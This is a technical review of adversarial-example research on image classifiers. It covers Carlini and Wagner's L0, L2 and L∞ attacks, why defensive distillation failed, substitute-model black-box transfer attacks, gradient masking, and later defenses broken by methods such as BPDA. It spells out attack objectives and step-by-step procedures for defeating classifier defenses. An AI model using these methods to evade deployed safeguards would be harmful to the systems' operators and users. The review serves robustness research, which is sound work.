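With c = 1, a search that uses the probability hardly moves. If each unit of movement changes the logit difference by one unit, the squared distance balances the starting slope of one millionth after a movement of only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Moving further takes a c of around a million, and the average c for f₄ was 10⁶. But the slope near the target is about 260,000 times as steep as at the start. The same c then makes the distance term negligible, and the search moves toward the target by whatever route lowers f fastest. The logit difference has a constant slope, so one value of c can balance it against the distance throughout the search.

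This happens on ordinary networks, but distillation makes it far worse. With logit gaps 83 times as large, the starting probability in the example would be about e⁻¹¹⁵⁴. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so no value of c can help.

### Which cross-entropy did badly

Misprints in the revised formulas for f₁ and f₅ make it unclear which loss performed badly. The printed f₁ is 1 minus the cross-entropy loss for the target, so minimizing it would move the image away from the target. The printed f₅ is −log(2F_t − 2), which is undefined because 2F_t − 2 is never positive.

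The first version of the paper compared the objectives with untargeted attacks, and there the formulas make sense. With s as the correct class, Carlini and Wagner define f₁ as 1 + log F_s and f₅ as −log(2 − 2F_s). The natural way to adapt these to a target is to put 1 − F_t in place of F_s, which turns their f₄ into exactly the targeted f₄ of the revision. It gives

f₁ = 1 + log(1 − F_t)

f₅ = −log(2F_t).

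The derivative of this f₁ with respect to the target's logit is −F_t. This agrees with the dissertation's remark that the gradient of f₁ is identical to F_t. It also agrees with the measured values, because the target's probability would be about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and about 1/2 where two classes tie.

The reconstructed f₅ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the target, apart from a constant. Its gradient does not vanish at the start, and its average distance is only 3% above that of f₆. If this reconstruction is right, the loss that did badly was not the one Szegedy and colleagues had used, and targeted cross-entropy is almost as good as the logit difference on an ordinary network, as long as the program does not round F_t to zero before taking the logarithm.

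### The logit difference

All three attacks use a version of f₆:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target, so the difference measures how far the target's logit is below it. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two are equal, and from then on only the distance term affects the search. With a larger κ, the attack searches for an image on which the target's logit exceeds the others by κ, which is useful for transfer attacks.

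Softmax saturation has no effect on f, because f uses the logits directly. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives this as the reason the attack works against defensive distillation. Larger logits don't stop the attack either. If distillation multiplied every logit by 83, f would be 83 times as large, and dividing c by 83 would restore the same search.

The logit difference also avoids the weaknesses of JSMA-Z. It uses only the largest competing logit, so classes with lower logits have no influence, and a change that raises all ten logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

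The public code for the three attacks, *nn robust attacks*, depends on users supplying logits. According to its instructions, the model should predict without the softmax. In *l0_attack.py*, which implements the L0 attack, Carlini (2016) added a check that stops the program with an error if a model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, unless the user explicitly overrides the check.

### Keeping pixels valid and choosing c

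To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the L2 attack searches over a new variable w and computes each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. The attack then searches for the w that minimizes the squared L2 distance plus c × f.

Carlini and Wagner also tried two kinds of clipping. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside f gives any pixel past the limit a gradient of zero, so the optimizer has no gradient to move it back into range. With f₆ and a random target, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f. The tanh formula did not shorten the distance compared with clipping after each step, but it allowed them to use any optimizer. They chose Adam, which was much faster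 than plain gradient descent and found equally good solutions.

The tanh formula also has a flat region. Because tanh reaches ±1 only at infinity, Carlini's code starts a fully black or white pixel at w ≈ ±7.6, where the slope of the pixel value with respect to w is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Most MNIST pixels start near one of these values. Adam can still move them because it scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

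Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack reaches the target. With f₆ on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The L2 attack also starts from several random points near the original image, because a single descent can end in a poor local minimum. In the first version, this reduced the average distance by 12%. The attack then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. If rounding spoils the result, the attack repairs it by changing single pixels one level at a time. The published success rates count only images that still work after rounding.

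Repeating the search for many values of c takes time. In their report on CleverHans, Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and suggest fixing c to speed it up. Carlini reports that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for a real attacker.

### The L0 and L∞ attacks

Gradient descent can't minimize a count of changed pixels, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack to find pixels it can do without:

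1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels to find a change δ that reaches the target.
3. Multiply each allowed pixel's change, δᵢ, by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel at the altered image. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering f.
4. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
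5. Go back to step 2. When the L2 attack fails, output the last image that reached the target.

In step 2, the attack starts from the previous round's solution instead of the original image, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. If the L2 attack fails, the program doubles c and tries again until the attack succeeds or c passes a very high limit.

The gradient in step 3 matters because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the logits much. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

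(Read literally, their formula freezes the wrong pixel. It selects the smallest product of gradient and change, but a useful pixel lowers f, which makes its product negative. Carlini's code uses absolute values, which avoids the problem. It also takes the gradient of the whole sum, including the distance, and can freeze several pixels per round.)

JSMA works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and adds them, so its early choices rely on the gradient at a barely altered image to predict which pixels will be useful later. The L0 attack starts with an image that already reaches the target and removes changes that aren't needed. Both are greedy, since JSMA never removes a pixel it has added and the L0 attack never unfreezes one, so either can miss the smallest possible set. The L0 attack also recomputes the values of all the remaining pixels in every round and can brighten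 or darken them by any amount, whereas JSMA as used on MNIST only sets pixels to white. Part of the L0 attack's advantage in the results may come from this freedom rather than the direction of the search.

The L∞ distance depends only on the largest pixel change, so penalizing it would not restrain the others. The L∞ attack instead penalizes every change larger than a threshold τ. It starts with τ = 1 and lowers τ by 10% each time it finds a solution with every change below the threshold, stopping when it finds no such solution.

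### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

For the revised paper, Carlini and Wagner used the architecture and training settings of the original work on defensive distillation. They again trained the distilled networks at T = 100. With random targets, Carlini gives these average numbers of changed pixels:

| Network | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | C&W L0 | 16 | 13 |
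| Undistilled | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 |
| Undistilled | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 |
| Distilled, T = 100 | C&W L0 | 19 | 15 |

Every attack in the table reached its target on every image. The JSMA results come from the CleverHans implementation, slightly modified for speed, with no limit on the number of pixels it could change.

The C&W attack changed fewer pixels on the distilled networks than JSMA did on the undistilled ones. With distillation, the C&W attack changed 19% more pixels on MNIST and 15% more on CIFAR-10 than it did without it.

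Papernot and colleagues based their robustness measure on the easiest target for each image, so using that target gives a closer comparison with their evaluation. On MNIST, they estimated that JSMA had to change about 108 pixels to reach the easiest target on a distilled network, up from 12 without distillation. The C&W attack needed 10 pixels on the distilled network and 8.5 on the undistilled one. On CIFAR-10, their estimate was 2.56% of the inputs, or about 79 color values. The C&W attack needed 7.4 pixels, which is at most 22 color values, counting three per pixel. The original estimates used different temperatures (T = 20 and T = 50), but the C&W attack's distances on MNIST did not depend on temperature.

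The other two distances are less favorable to the claim that distillation adds nothing:

| Distance | Dataset | Undistilled | Distilled, T = 100 | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77 |

The L2 and L∞ attacks also succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, with the L2 attack performing slightly worse than on undistilled networks and the L∞ attack about equally well. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 both distances rose by about 80%. The changes to the images were still tiny, since an L∞ distance of 0.023 changes no color value by more than about 6 levels out of 255.

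(One entry for the distilled CIFAR-10 network must be a misprint. It gives an average L∞ distance of 0.002 for the easiest target, but in an image with 256 levels, the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004.)

### How strong the new attacks were

On the undistilled networks, the earlier DeepFool attack, which is untargeted and tries to minimize L2 distance, needed an average distance of 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The C&W L2 attack needed 1.36 and 0.17 for the easiest target.

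The C&W attack's advantage was much smaller for L∞. FGSM applied in small repeated steps reached random targets on every image, at an average distance of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for the C&W attack. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, FGSM's average distance was smaller, 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini says that the new attacks found closer examples for every distance metric and dataset.

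The difference was largest on ImageNet. All three C&W attacks reached a randomly chosen target class on all 1,000 photographs. The L0 attack changed an average of 410 of 89,401 pixels, and the L∞ attack needed a distance of only 0.006.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the black-image experiment, in which JSMA had produced recognizable shapes for four of the ten digits. None of the images from the C&W attacks looked like its target digit. The shapes were evidently not needed to fool the network, and JSMA may have produced them only because it changed more pixels than necessary.

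### What changed between the two versions

Carlini and Wagner reported a larger effect of distillation in the August 2016 version than in the revision. They had tested it only on MNIST, using a smaller network they had trained themselves. With distillation, the average number of changed pixels (the L0 distance) rose from 22.3 to 31.4, the L2 distance from 1.51 to 1.84, and the L∞ distance from 0.14 to 0.34. They granted that distillation had added at least some security, though much less than its authors had claimed. In the revision, they used the architecture from the original distillation work, and most of the L0 and L∞ increases on MNIST disappeared.

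In the first version, Carlini and Wagner explained all the JSMA results on MNIST from earlier papers as results of an attack on the logits. In the revision, they added the distinction between JSMA-F and JSMA-Z and a separate explanation for JSMA-F.

Carlini and Wagner also changed their explanation for the poor results of cross-entropy. In the first version, they blamed the objective's lack of a lower limit. After the image has left its class, the search can keep lowering f by moving further away, so it finds confident but distant adversarial examples. In the revision, they instead emphasized the mismatch between the gradients at the start and at the goal. The two explanations are compatible, since a c large enough to get the search started also increases the reward for overshooting.

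The first version also reports a measurement relevant to FGSM's unexplained failure after division by T. Carlini and Wagner compared FGSM's chosen direction with random directions. On undistilled networks, FGSM's direction often did 10 standard deviations better than the average random one. On a distilled network, with the logits divided by T, it did only 1 standard deviation better. This suggests that the first gradient on their distilled network, whatever its size, was a poor indicator of which direction to perturb the input. The revision omits the measurement, and the result remains hard to reconcile with TGSM's success on distilled networks.

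### The temperature experiment

The revision added a direct test of whether temperature makes a network more robust. Carlini and Wagner trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and the C&W L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in the original evaluation. The average distance between the original images and the L2 attack's adversarial examples did not change with temperature, and Carlini gives the correlation as −0.05.

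The new experiment reproduces the steady decline in JSMA's success as temperature rises, even though the average distance to the nearest known adversarial examples stays the same. In the original evaluation, that decline had looked like evidence that more distillation gave more protection.

The correlation covers about 20 networks, so it can't rule out a weak trend. It would also not show a change confined to the lowest temperatures, such as a jump between T = 1 and T = 5. But an effect close to the size of the drop in JSMA's success rate in the original experiment, from 91% to 0.45%, would have been obvious.

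### What the remaining increase can mean

The temperature experiment makes it unlikely that high temperature caused the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. If it had, the distance should have been lower at T = 1 than at T = 100. The cause might be the second round of training, the soft labels, or ordinary variation between training runs. Each average describes a single trained network, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Variation between images is a less likely cause. In the first version, the number of changed pixels had a standard deviation of 12 to 14 across images. If the revised networks were similar, averages over 1,000 images would be accurate to about half a pixel, much less than the three-pixel increase on MNIST.

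The distances are also upper bounds, like those of any attack. A larger distance on the distilled network could mean that its adversarial examples are further away, or only that the attack is worse at finding the closest ones. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows how large such errors can be by comparing C&W results with the true minimum, found by Reluplex, a program that can prove no closer adversarial example exists. In the runs that finished, the C&W distances were on average within 11.6% of the minimum for L∞ and within 6.2% for L1, the sum of all the pixel changes. But on a network trained to resist attacks, the true minimum for images of the digit 9 was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's result. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example.

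Errors of this size could account for the 13% increase in L∞ distance on MNIST, and perhaps for the other MNIST increases. They are less likely to account for the increases of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner ran the temperature experiment only on MNIST, so it remains unclear whether distillation moved the CIFAR-10 boundaries somewhat and whether temperature contributed.

A different attack, which limits the change to each pixel, had similar results. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this attack reached nearly 100% success on undistilled networks once the limit was above 7, in that paper's units, and on distilled networks once it was above 9. The threshold for distilled networks held over a wide range of temperatures.

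## Transfer attacks and the revised defense, 2016 to 2017

The C&W attacks break a distilled network by using its logits. A transfer attack does not use the network's internals. The attacker crafts an adversarial example on a different network, one with usable gradients, and then submits it to the defended network. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed in 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. Transfer attacks exploit this property, which is called transferability.

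In their original paper on the defense, Papernot and colleagues wrote that even if an attacker knows about the distillation, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". A transfer attack needs no such adaptation, and the attacker doesn't have to know that there is a defense.

### Building a substitute

An attacker who can only submit images and read the predicted class first needs a network to attack. Papernot, McDaniel and four co-authors described how to make one in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016):

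1. Collect a small set of suitable images and choose an architecture for the substitute network.
2. Submit the images to the target network and record the class it gives each one.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on these images and classes.
4. From each image, make a new one by moving every pixel by a fixed amount, in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for the recorded class. Add the new images to the set, which doubles it.
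5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then attack the substitute with FGSM or JSMA.

They tried this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for its users and returned only class labels. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they trained a substitute that classified 81.20% of the other test images correctly. FGSM images made on the substitute with ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time. When they started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00%, but the images still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time.

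### The substitute attack on distilled networks

The paper first appeared in February 2016, and an early version puts defenses outside its scope. In July, Papernot and McDaniel reported that distillation stops FGSM. The paper's revision of 7 November 2016 includes the experiment on defensive distillation.

For the revision, the researchers distilled MNIST networks at T = 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each one with FGSM, both directly and through a substitute. The direct attack failed, as it had in July, but the attack through the substitute succeeded at all three temperatures. They published the success rates only as curves for different values of ε.

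This experiment separates the distilled network's gradients from its predictions more cleanly than its authors point out. The attacker sees only class labels, which the test temperature doesn't affect, so saturation can't influence the result.

In the same paper, the researchers also tested adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. When they trained a network on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, the substitute attack still fooled it up to 71.25% of the time. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the attack no longer worked. Because the substitute attack can fail against a defended network, its success against the distilled networks is more informative.

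This result is weaker evidence of how close the adversarial examples are to the original images. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 distance of 8.4, or somewhat less if the attacker clips pixels to the valid range. The C&W L2 attack needed an average distance of only 2.2 on a distilled network.

Larger changes help an adversarial example transfer. The researchers used JSMA to keep switching on pixels after the substitute's output had already changed, then tested the images on an ordinary network. The network misclassified 14.70% of images with 56 pixels changed (7.14% of the image), averaged over several substitute architectures, and 55.53% of those with 224 pixels changed (28.57%).

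Katzir and Elovici argue that distilled networks are open to this attack because distillation makes a network more certain of whatever class the original network would have chosen. If the original misclassifies an image, the distilled network makes the same mistake with more certainty. But the attack only requires the distilled network to choose a wrong class, however certain it is. Their argument assumes that the two networks agree on altered images, which is most of what needs explaining.

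According to an early version of the black-box paper, FGSM produces the same adversarial image for two networks whose gradients have the same signs. The researchers compared the signs for substitutes and an ordinary target network on MNIST and found them strongly correlated, especially for pixels near the center of the image, where the digits are. If distillation leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were, the directions that cross them should also be roughly the same, even if a computer can't calculate them from the distilled network's probabilities.

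### The origin of "gradient masking"

The November 2016 revision also introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that "reduce gradients used by adversarial crafting in small neighborhoods" of the training data. The conference version came out in 2017, so later papers, including one by Athalye and Carlini (2018), cite the term with that year.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey Papernot co-wrote the same month, explains the term "gradient masking". Some defenses train a network to have small derivatives with respect to its input, which masks the gradients an attacker would follow from a training image. But the attacker can still use the gradients of an undefended substitute network to make adversarial images that also fool the defended one. The survey concludes that a transfer attack can evade any defense that disrupts the search for adversarial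 examples without correcting the wrong predictions. It also mentions a variant of JSMA that distillation had failed to stop "on one dataset", evidently the modified attack by Carlini and Wagner.

"Gradient masking" has two meanings here. It can mean that the network is smooth close to its training data, which the defender may have intended and which may make the network somewhat more robust to small changes. It can also mean that the gradients have become useless while the errors remain. The difference matters for distillation, where the gradients vanish only because the defender changes the temperature after training. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), a post on the CleverHans library's blog, describes this case better when it says that adversarial training and defensive distillation "accidentally perform a kind of gradient masking". By May 2017, Papernot and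 McDaniel were using the term in the second sense, for a defense that destroys the gradients an attack needs instead of reducing the model's error.

### Confidence and transfer

Carlini and Wagner had more control over their transfer attacks because their objective included a constant, κ, that sets how confidently the first network must misclassify the image. With κ = 0, the search stops just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different network may well classify the image differently.

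Carlini and Wagner tested whether images made with a larger κ transfer better, using two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second network rose linearly with κ and leveled off near 100% at about κ = 20. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. The examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

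Two later papers repeated the distilled half of this experiment on MNIST, also at T = 100, and got somewhat lower rates. *EAD* (2017) found that C&W examples transferred best at κ = 40, about 88% of the time. Its new attack, which penalizes the L1 distance as well as the L2 distance, reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), another optimization attack reached nearly 98% for an average target at κ = 50, using 9,000 examples for each value of κ. Its rate fell above κ = 50 because such confident examples were hard to produce even on the undefended network. A low transfer rate at very high κ can therefore mean that the attack failed on the undefended network, not that the distilled network resisted it.

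Part of the difference between 88% and 100% may come from how success was defined. Carlini and Wagner plot targeted and untargeted transfer separately but don't say which one their 100% refers to. In both repeats, examples made with κ = 0 rarely transferred to a distilled network. *EAD* also tested repeated FGSM-type steps, which have no confidence setting, and fewer than 2% of those examples transferred.

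### What the gap between κ = 20 and κ = 40 can mean

Carlini and Wagner call the gap interesting but do not discuss it further. It deserves more attention because saturation cannot have caused it. As in the substitute attack, success depends only on which class the distilled network predicts, so the gap must come from where the network's decision boundaries lie.

Distillation may have moved the boundaries a little further from the images, so that an example has to overshoot by more to cross them. This would fit the direct attacks, where the average L2 distance on MNIST was 25% larger with distillation. Doubling κ from 20 to 40, however, would probably increase the distance by less than a factor of two. Suppose an image's target logit starts 14 below the highest logit, the attack reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 1.76, and the logits keep changing at the same rate after that. A lead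 of 20 would then require a distance of about 4.3, and a lead of 40 about 6.8. These distances are rough guesses, since Carlini and Wagner plot transfer rates without distances, but they suggest a ratio of about 1.6.

The boundaries could also be just as close but in slightly different places. Two ordinary networks trained in the same way may resemble each other more than either resembles a distilled one. An example tuned to one ordinary network would then transfer less well to the distilled network than to the other ordinary one, even if the distilled network had adversarial examples of its own at the same distance. This probably explains at least part of the gap, because the 25% increase in distance found with the direct attacks seems too small to account for all of it.

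Carlini and Wagner do not report results for networks distilled at T = 1, which would show whether temperature matters, or for several networks of each kind, which would show how much κ varies by chance. They conclude that a robust defense must break transferability, since otherwise an attacker can always develop the attack on an easier network.

### Extended defensive distillation

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted most of this criticism. They wrote that "defensive distillation can now be evaded", named the substitute attack and the C&W attacks as the two ways to evade it, and attributed the success of the C&W attacks to gradient masking. They also referred to the "numerical instabilities" of the original method. In May 2017 they proposed a version meant to resist both kinds of attack.

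The new version still trains two networks in succession, but both run at T = 1 throughout. (A caption in the paper allows higher temperatures for the second network; the main text does not.) The first network learns from ordinary labels. The defender then runs each training image through it N times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on every pass. If z^m is the list of logits from pass m and z̄ is the average list, the uncertainty of the image is

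σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼ^m − z̄ⱼ)².

The second network has an additional output, an outlier class intended for adversarial examples. Its training labels divide the probability between this class and the correct one:

- correct class: 1 − α σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

Here σ_max is the largest uncertainty in the training set, and α sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Papernot and McDaniel used α = 0.9, which gives labels like these:

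| σ(x)/σ_max | Label for the correct class | Label for the outlier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Above a ratio of about 0.56, the label trains the network to classify a legitimate training image as an outlier. Raising α lowers this threshold, and Papernot and McDaniel found that the network increasingly classified legitimate images as outliers once α reached 1.

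The revised defense keeps very little of the original. The original's rationale was that soft labels convey how much an image resembles each of the wrong classes, and the new labels discard that information. The revision also drops the raised temperature. It still uses one network to produce labels for another with almost the same architecture.

The measure of uncertainty is also debatable. If dropout moved all ten logits up and down together, σ would be large even though the predicted probabilities would not change.

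To protect against smaller perturbations, Papernot and McDaniel added a term to the training loss:

−γ × max(largest wrong logit − correct logit, 40),

where the outlier class doesn't count as wrong and γ = 0.0005. As printed, this has no effect unless a wrong digit leads the correct one by more than 40, and then it rewards a larger lead. They presumably meant a positive sign in front and −40 inside, which would reward the correct logit for leading by up to 40. A lead that large would leave each wrong digit with a probability below 10⁻¹⁷, so the softmax could saturate again as far as the ten digits are concerned.

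### Results on MNIST

Papernot and McDaniel tested the extended defense on MNIST with N = 20 passes, and using more brought no improvement. The defended network classified 97.28% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and put fewer than 1% of legitimate images in the outlier class.

Papernot and McDaniel attacked the revised defense with the fast gradient method (the family that includes FGSM), JSMA, and a C&W-style attack that they call AdaDelta after its optimizer. These attacks fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. They counted an adversarial example as stopped if the defended network assigned it either its original class or the outlier class. For the fast gradient method and JSMA, the network stopped a large fraction of the examples with an L2 distance below 4, though they show the exact fractions only as curves. They observed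 that above a distance of 5, the changes begin to alter the digit itself. The AdaDelta attack still had what they call an evasion window when its own κ was between 2 and 2.5.

Resistance up to a distance of 4 would be an advance, since C&W examples for the original distilled network were at 2.2 on average. But the fast gradient result is flawed, at least when the attacker has the defended network. The label for a typical image gives every wrong digit a 0 and the outlier class slightly more than 0, so the outlier class should rank second. The gradient of the loss for the correct label then points mostly toward the outlier class. An attacker who follows it pushes the image into that class, the only wrong answer that counts as a success for the defense.

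JSMA and AdaDelta avoid this problem because Papernot and McDaniel gave them a digit as the target. It is odd, though, that AdaDelta worked only for a narrow range of κ. If its objective compares the target with all the other outputs, including the outlier class, then every image that meets the objective fools the network, whatever κ is. So either the search failed for the examples that were stopped, or the objective left out the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel don't print the objective, so both explanations are possible.

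They also ran transfer attacks, crafting examples on defended and undefended networks with the same architecture and training data. The error rates were similar to those of the direct attacks, and slightly more examples landed in the outlier class. They took this as a sign that the new version was less prone to gradient masking, since masking would have been evident if transfer attacks had worked well while direct attacks worked poorly.

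The test with undefended substitutes is their best evidence, because such a substitute has no outlier class to misdirect the fast gradient method. The evidence is weaker for the AdaDelta attack. They discuss values of κ around 2, while Carlini and Wagner needed about 20 for reliable transfer between two ordinary networks. The scales may differ between networks, but at κ = 2 an undefended target might have stopped most of the examples too.

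Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. They tested one dataset, and they ran JSMA and AdaDelta on fewer images than the fast gradient method because those two attacks required more computation. They offer no formal guarantee. They acknowledge that the defense helps less as the changes to the images grow, and suggest combining it with adversarial training.

There seems to be no published adaptive attack on extended defensive distillation. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still describes the method, including the finding that it flags transferred examples more often than direct ones. The closest relevant result is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which appeared in the same month as the proposal and defeated ten other detection defenses by constructing new loss functions. Extended defensive distillation is partly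 a detector, so this result is a reason to doubt it, though not a test of it. An adaptive attack would be easy to set up. It would apply the C&W L2 attack to all eleven logits, so that the target's logit must exceed the outlier class's as well as the others, and start the search from several points.

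## Later defenses that hid their gradients, 2017 to 2026

Saturation was a side effect of defensive distillation. In March 2017, two months before Papernot and McDaniel published their extended version, Nayebi and Ganguli's *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* proposed inducing saturation deliberately as a defense.

### Saturated neurons

Nayebi and Ganguli started from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Parts of biological neurons behave more like switches than sums, and small changes don't flip a switch that is far from its switching point. To train a network with switch-like neurons, Nayebi and Ganguli penalized unsaturated neurons. A sigmoid neuron turns its input z into an output σ(z) between 0 and 1. Its penalty was proportional to its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is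 small only when the output is close to 0 or 1.

They tested the networks on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The saturated sigmoid network classified 94.43% of the altered images correctly, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 81.71% for an adversarially trained one. They also tried gradient descent toward a chosen wrong class. This usually fooled ordinary networks within ten steps, but in some cases it failed to fool the saturated network even after 30 million steps.

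Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in April with *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They had no access to the original code, so they trained their own networks with the same penalty. They found that the saturated sigmoid network kept an accuracy of 96.6% under FGSM because more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

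The zeros come from rounding, as they do in distilled networks, but here they arise in the hidden neurons. In 32-bit arithmetic σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, so a program that computes the slope as σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) gets 0. In a distilled network the tiny factor belongs to the softmax, after the logits, so an attacker can avoid it by using the logits. Here the tiny factors come between the pixels and the logits, so the logits' gradients vanish too. This probably explains why targeted gradient descent failed here, although a single targeted step fools many distilled networks. The large derivative at the target's logit shrinks to almost nothing as it is propagated back to the pixels.

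Brendel and Bethge repaired the attack by lowering the gain of the sigmoid neurons, the factor that multiplies their inputs, while computing the gradient. Unlike dividing the logits by T, this changes the network slightly, but a strongly saturated neuron stays close to 0 or 1, so the softened copy still approximates the original well. Using the copy's gradients, FGSM reduced the original network's accuracy to 1.7%. In a second network, built from neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the softmax had saturated instead. Scaling down the last layer, which is essentially how Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA, let the attack reduce this network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

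Brendel and Bethge write that they cannot be certain the original networks would fail in the same way, and they did not repeat the long targeted attacks. But the original evidence was now weak, because a test that returns the image unchanged provides no information about the network.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked at how common such failures were. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way the defense is built. They distinguish three kinds:

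- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense includes a step without a useful slope, such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defense alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times in a row, so that the chain rule multiplies a very long series of factors.

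Defensive distillation does not fit this scheme neatly. Its gradients vanish, but in a single layer rather than over a long chain of computations, and numerical problems fall under the definition of shattered gradients.

For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defended network unchanged to get the output, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that breaks it. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel to one decimal place, 0.52 becomes 0.5. The rounding has a slope of 0, so any gradient that passes through it becomes 0. But rounding hardly changes the pixel, so the attack can treat it as having a slope of 1, as if the pixel had passed through unchanged. If the rest of the network has a gradient of 3 at the rounded pixel, the attack uses 3 as the gradient for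 the original pixel.

Against randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Against defenses that put the input through a long chain of computations, they either used BPDA again or searched only among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

Four of the seven cases show how the claims and the tests fitted together:

| Defense | What hid the gradient | Original test | Accuracy claimed (%) | Accuracy after the new attack (%) |
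|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Each pixel becomes a row of 0s and 1s | An attack designed for the encoding, but a weak one | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compression, or rebuilding the image from patches of other images | No successful attack with full access | Over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | A new random layout for each run | An attack on a small fixed set of layouts | 32.8 | 0 |
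| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long chain of computations that cleans the image | No attack through the whole chain | 46 | 9 |

Adversarial training without the thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust, presumably because the network learned to resist the weak attack used in training. The papers on PixelDefend and random resizing had each considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. The PixelDefend paper cited vanishing gradients and the computation required, and the random resizing paper called an attack over more layouts computationally impossible.

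The cause also differs from softmax saturation, so an attacker has to respond differently. A saturated softmax has a correct gradient that the computer fails to represent, and an attacker can recover it by using the logits or higher precision. With rounding, the exact gradient is zero, so higher precision does not help and the attacker has to use the gradient of a different function. With a random defense, the gradient is correct, but only for one random draw that will not come up again.

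Athalye and colleagues report that they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. "Completely" slightly overstates the result for PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy. Another of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its creators had told Athalye and colleagues that it was not meant as a defense. Defense-GAN, the partly broken one, still classified 55% of the altered MNIST images correctly. The two papers whose claims held up both used adversarial training, and one of them had claimed only 16% accuracy.

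### A robustness score without an attack

If failed attacks prove so little, one alternative is to estimate robustness without attacking. CLEVER, a score also presented at ICLR 2018, estimates how far an image must move before it can change class. For a chosen wrong class it computes

score = min(g / L, R),

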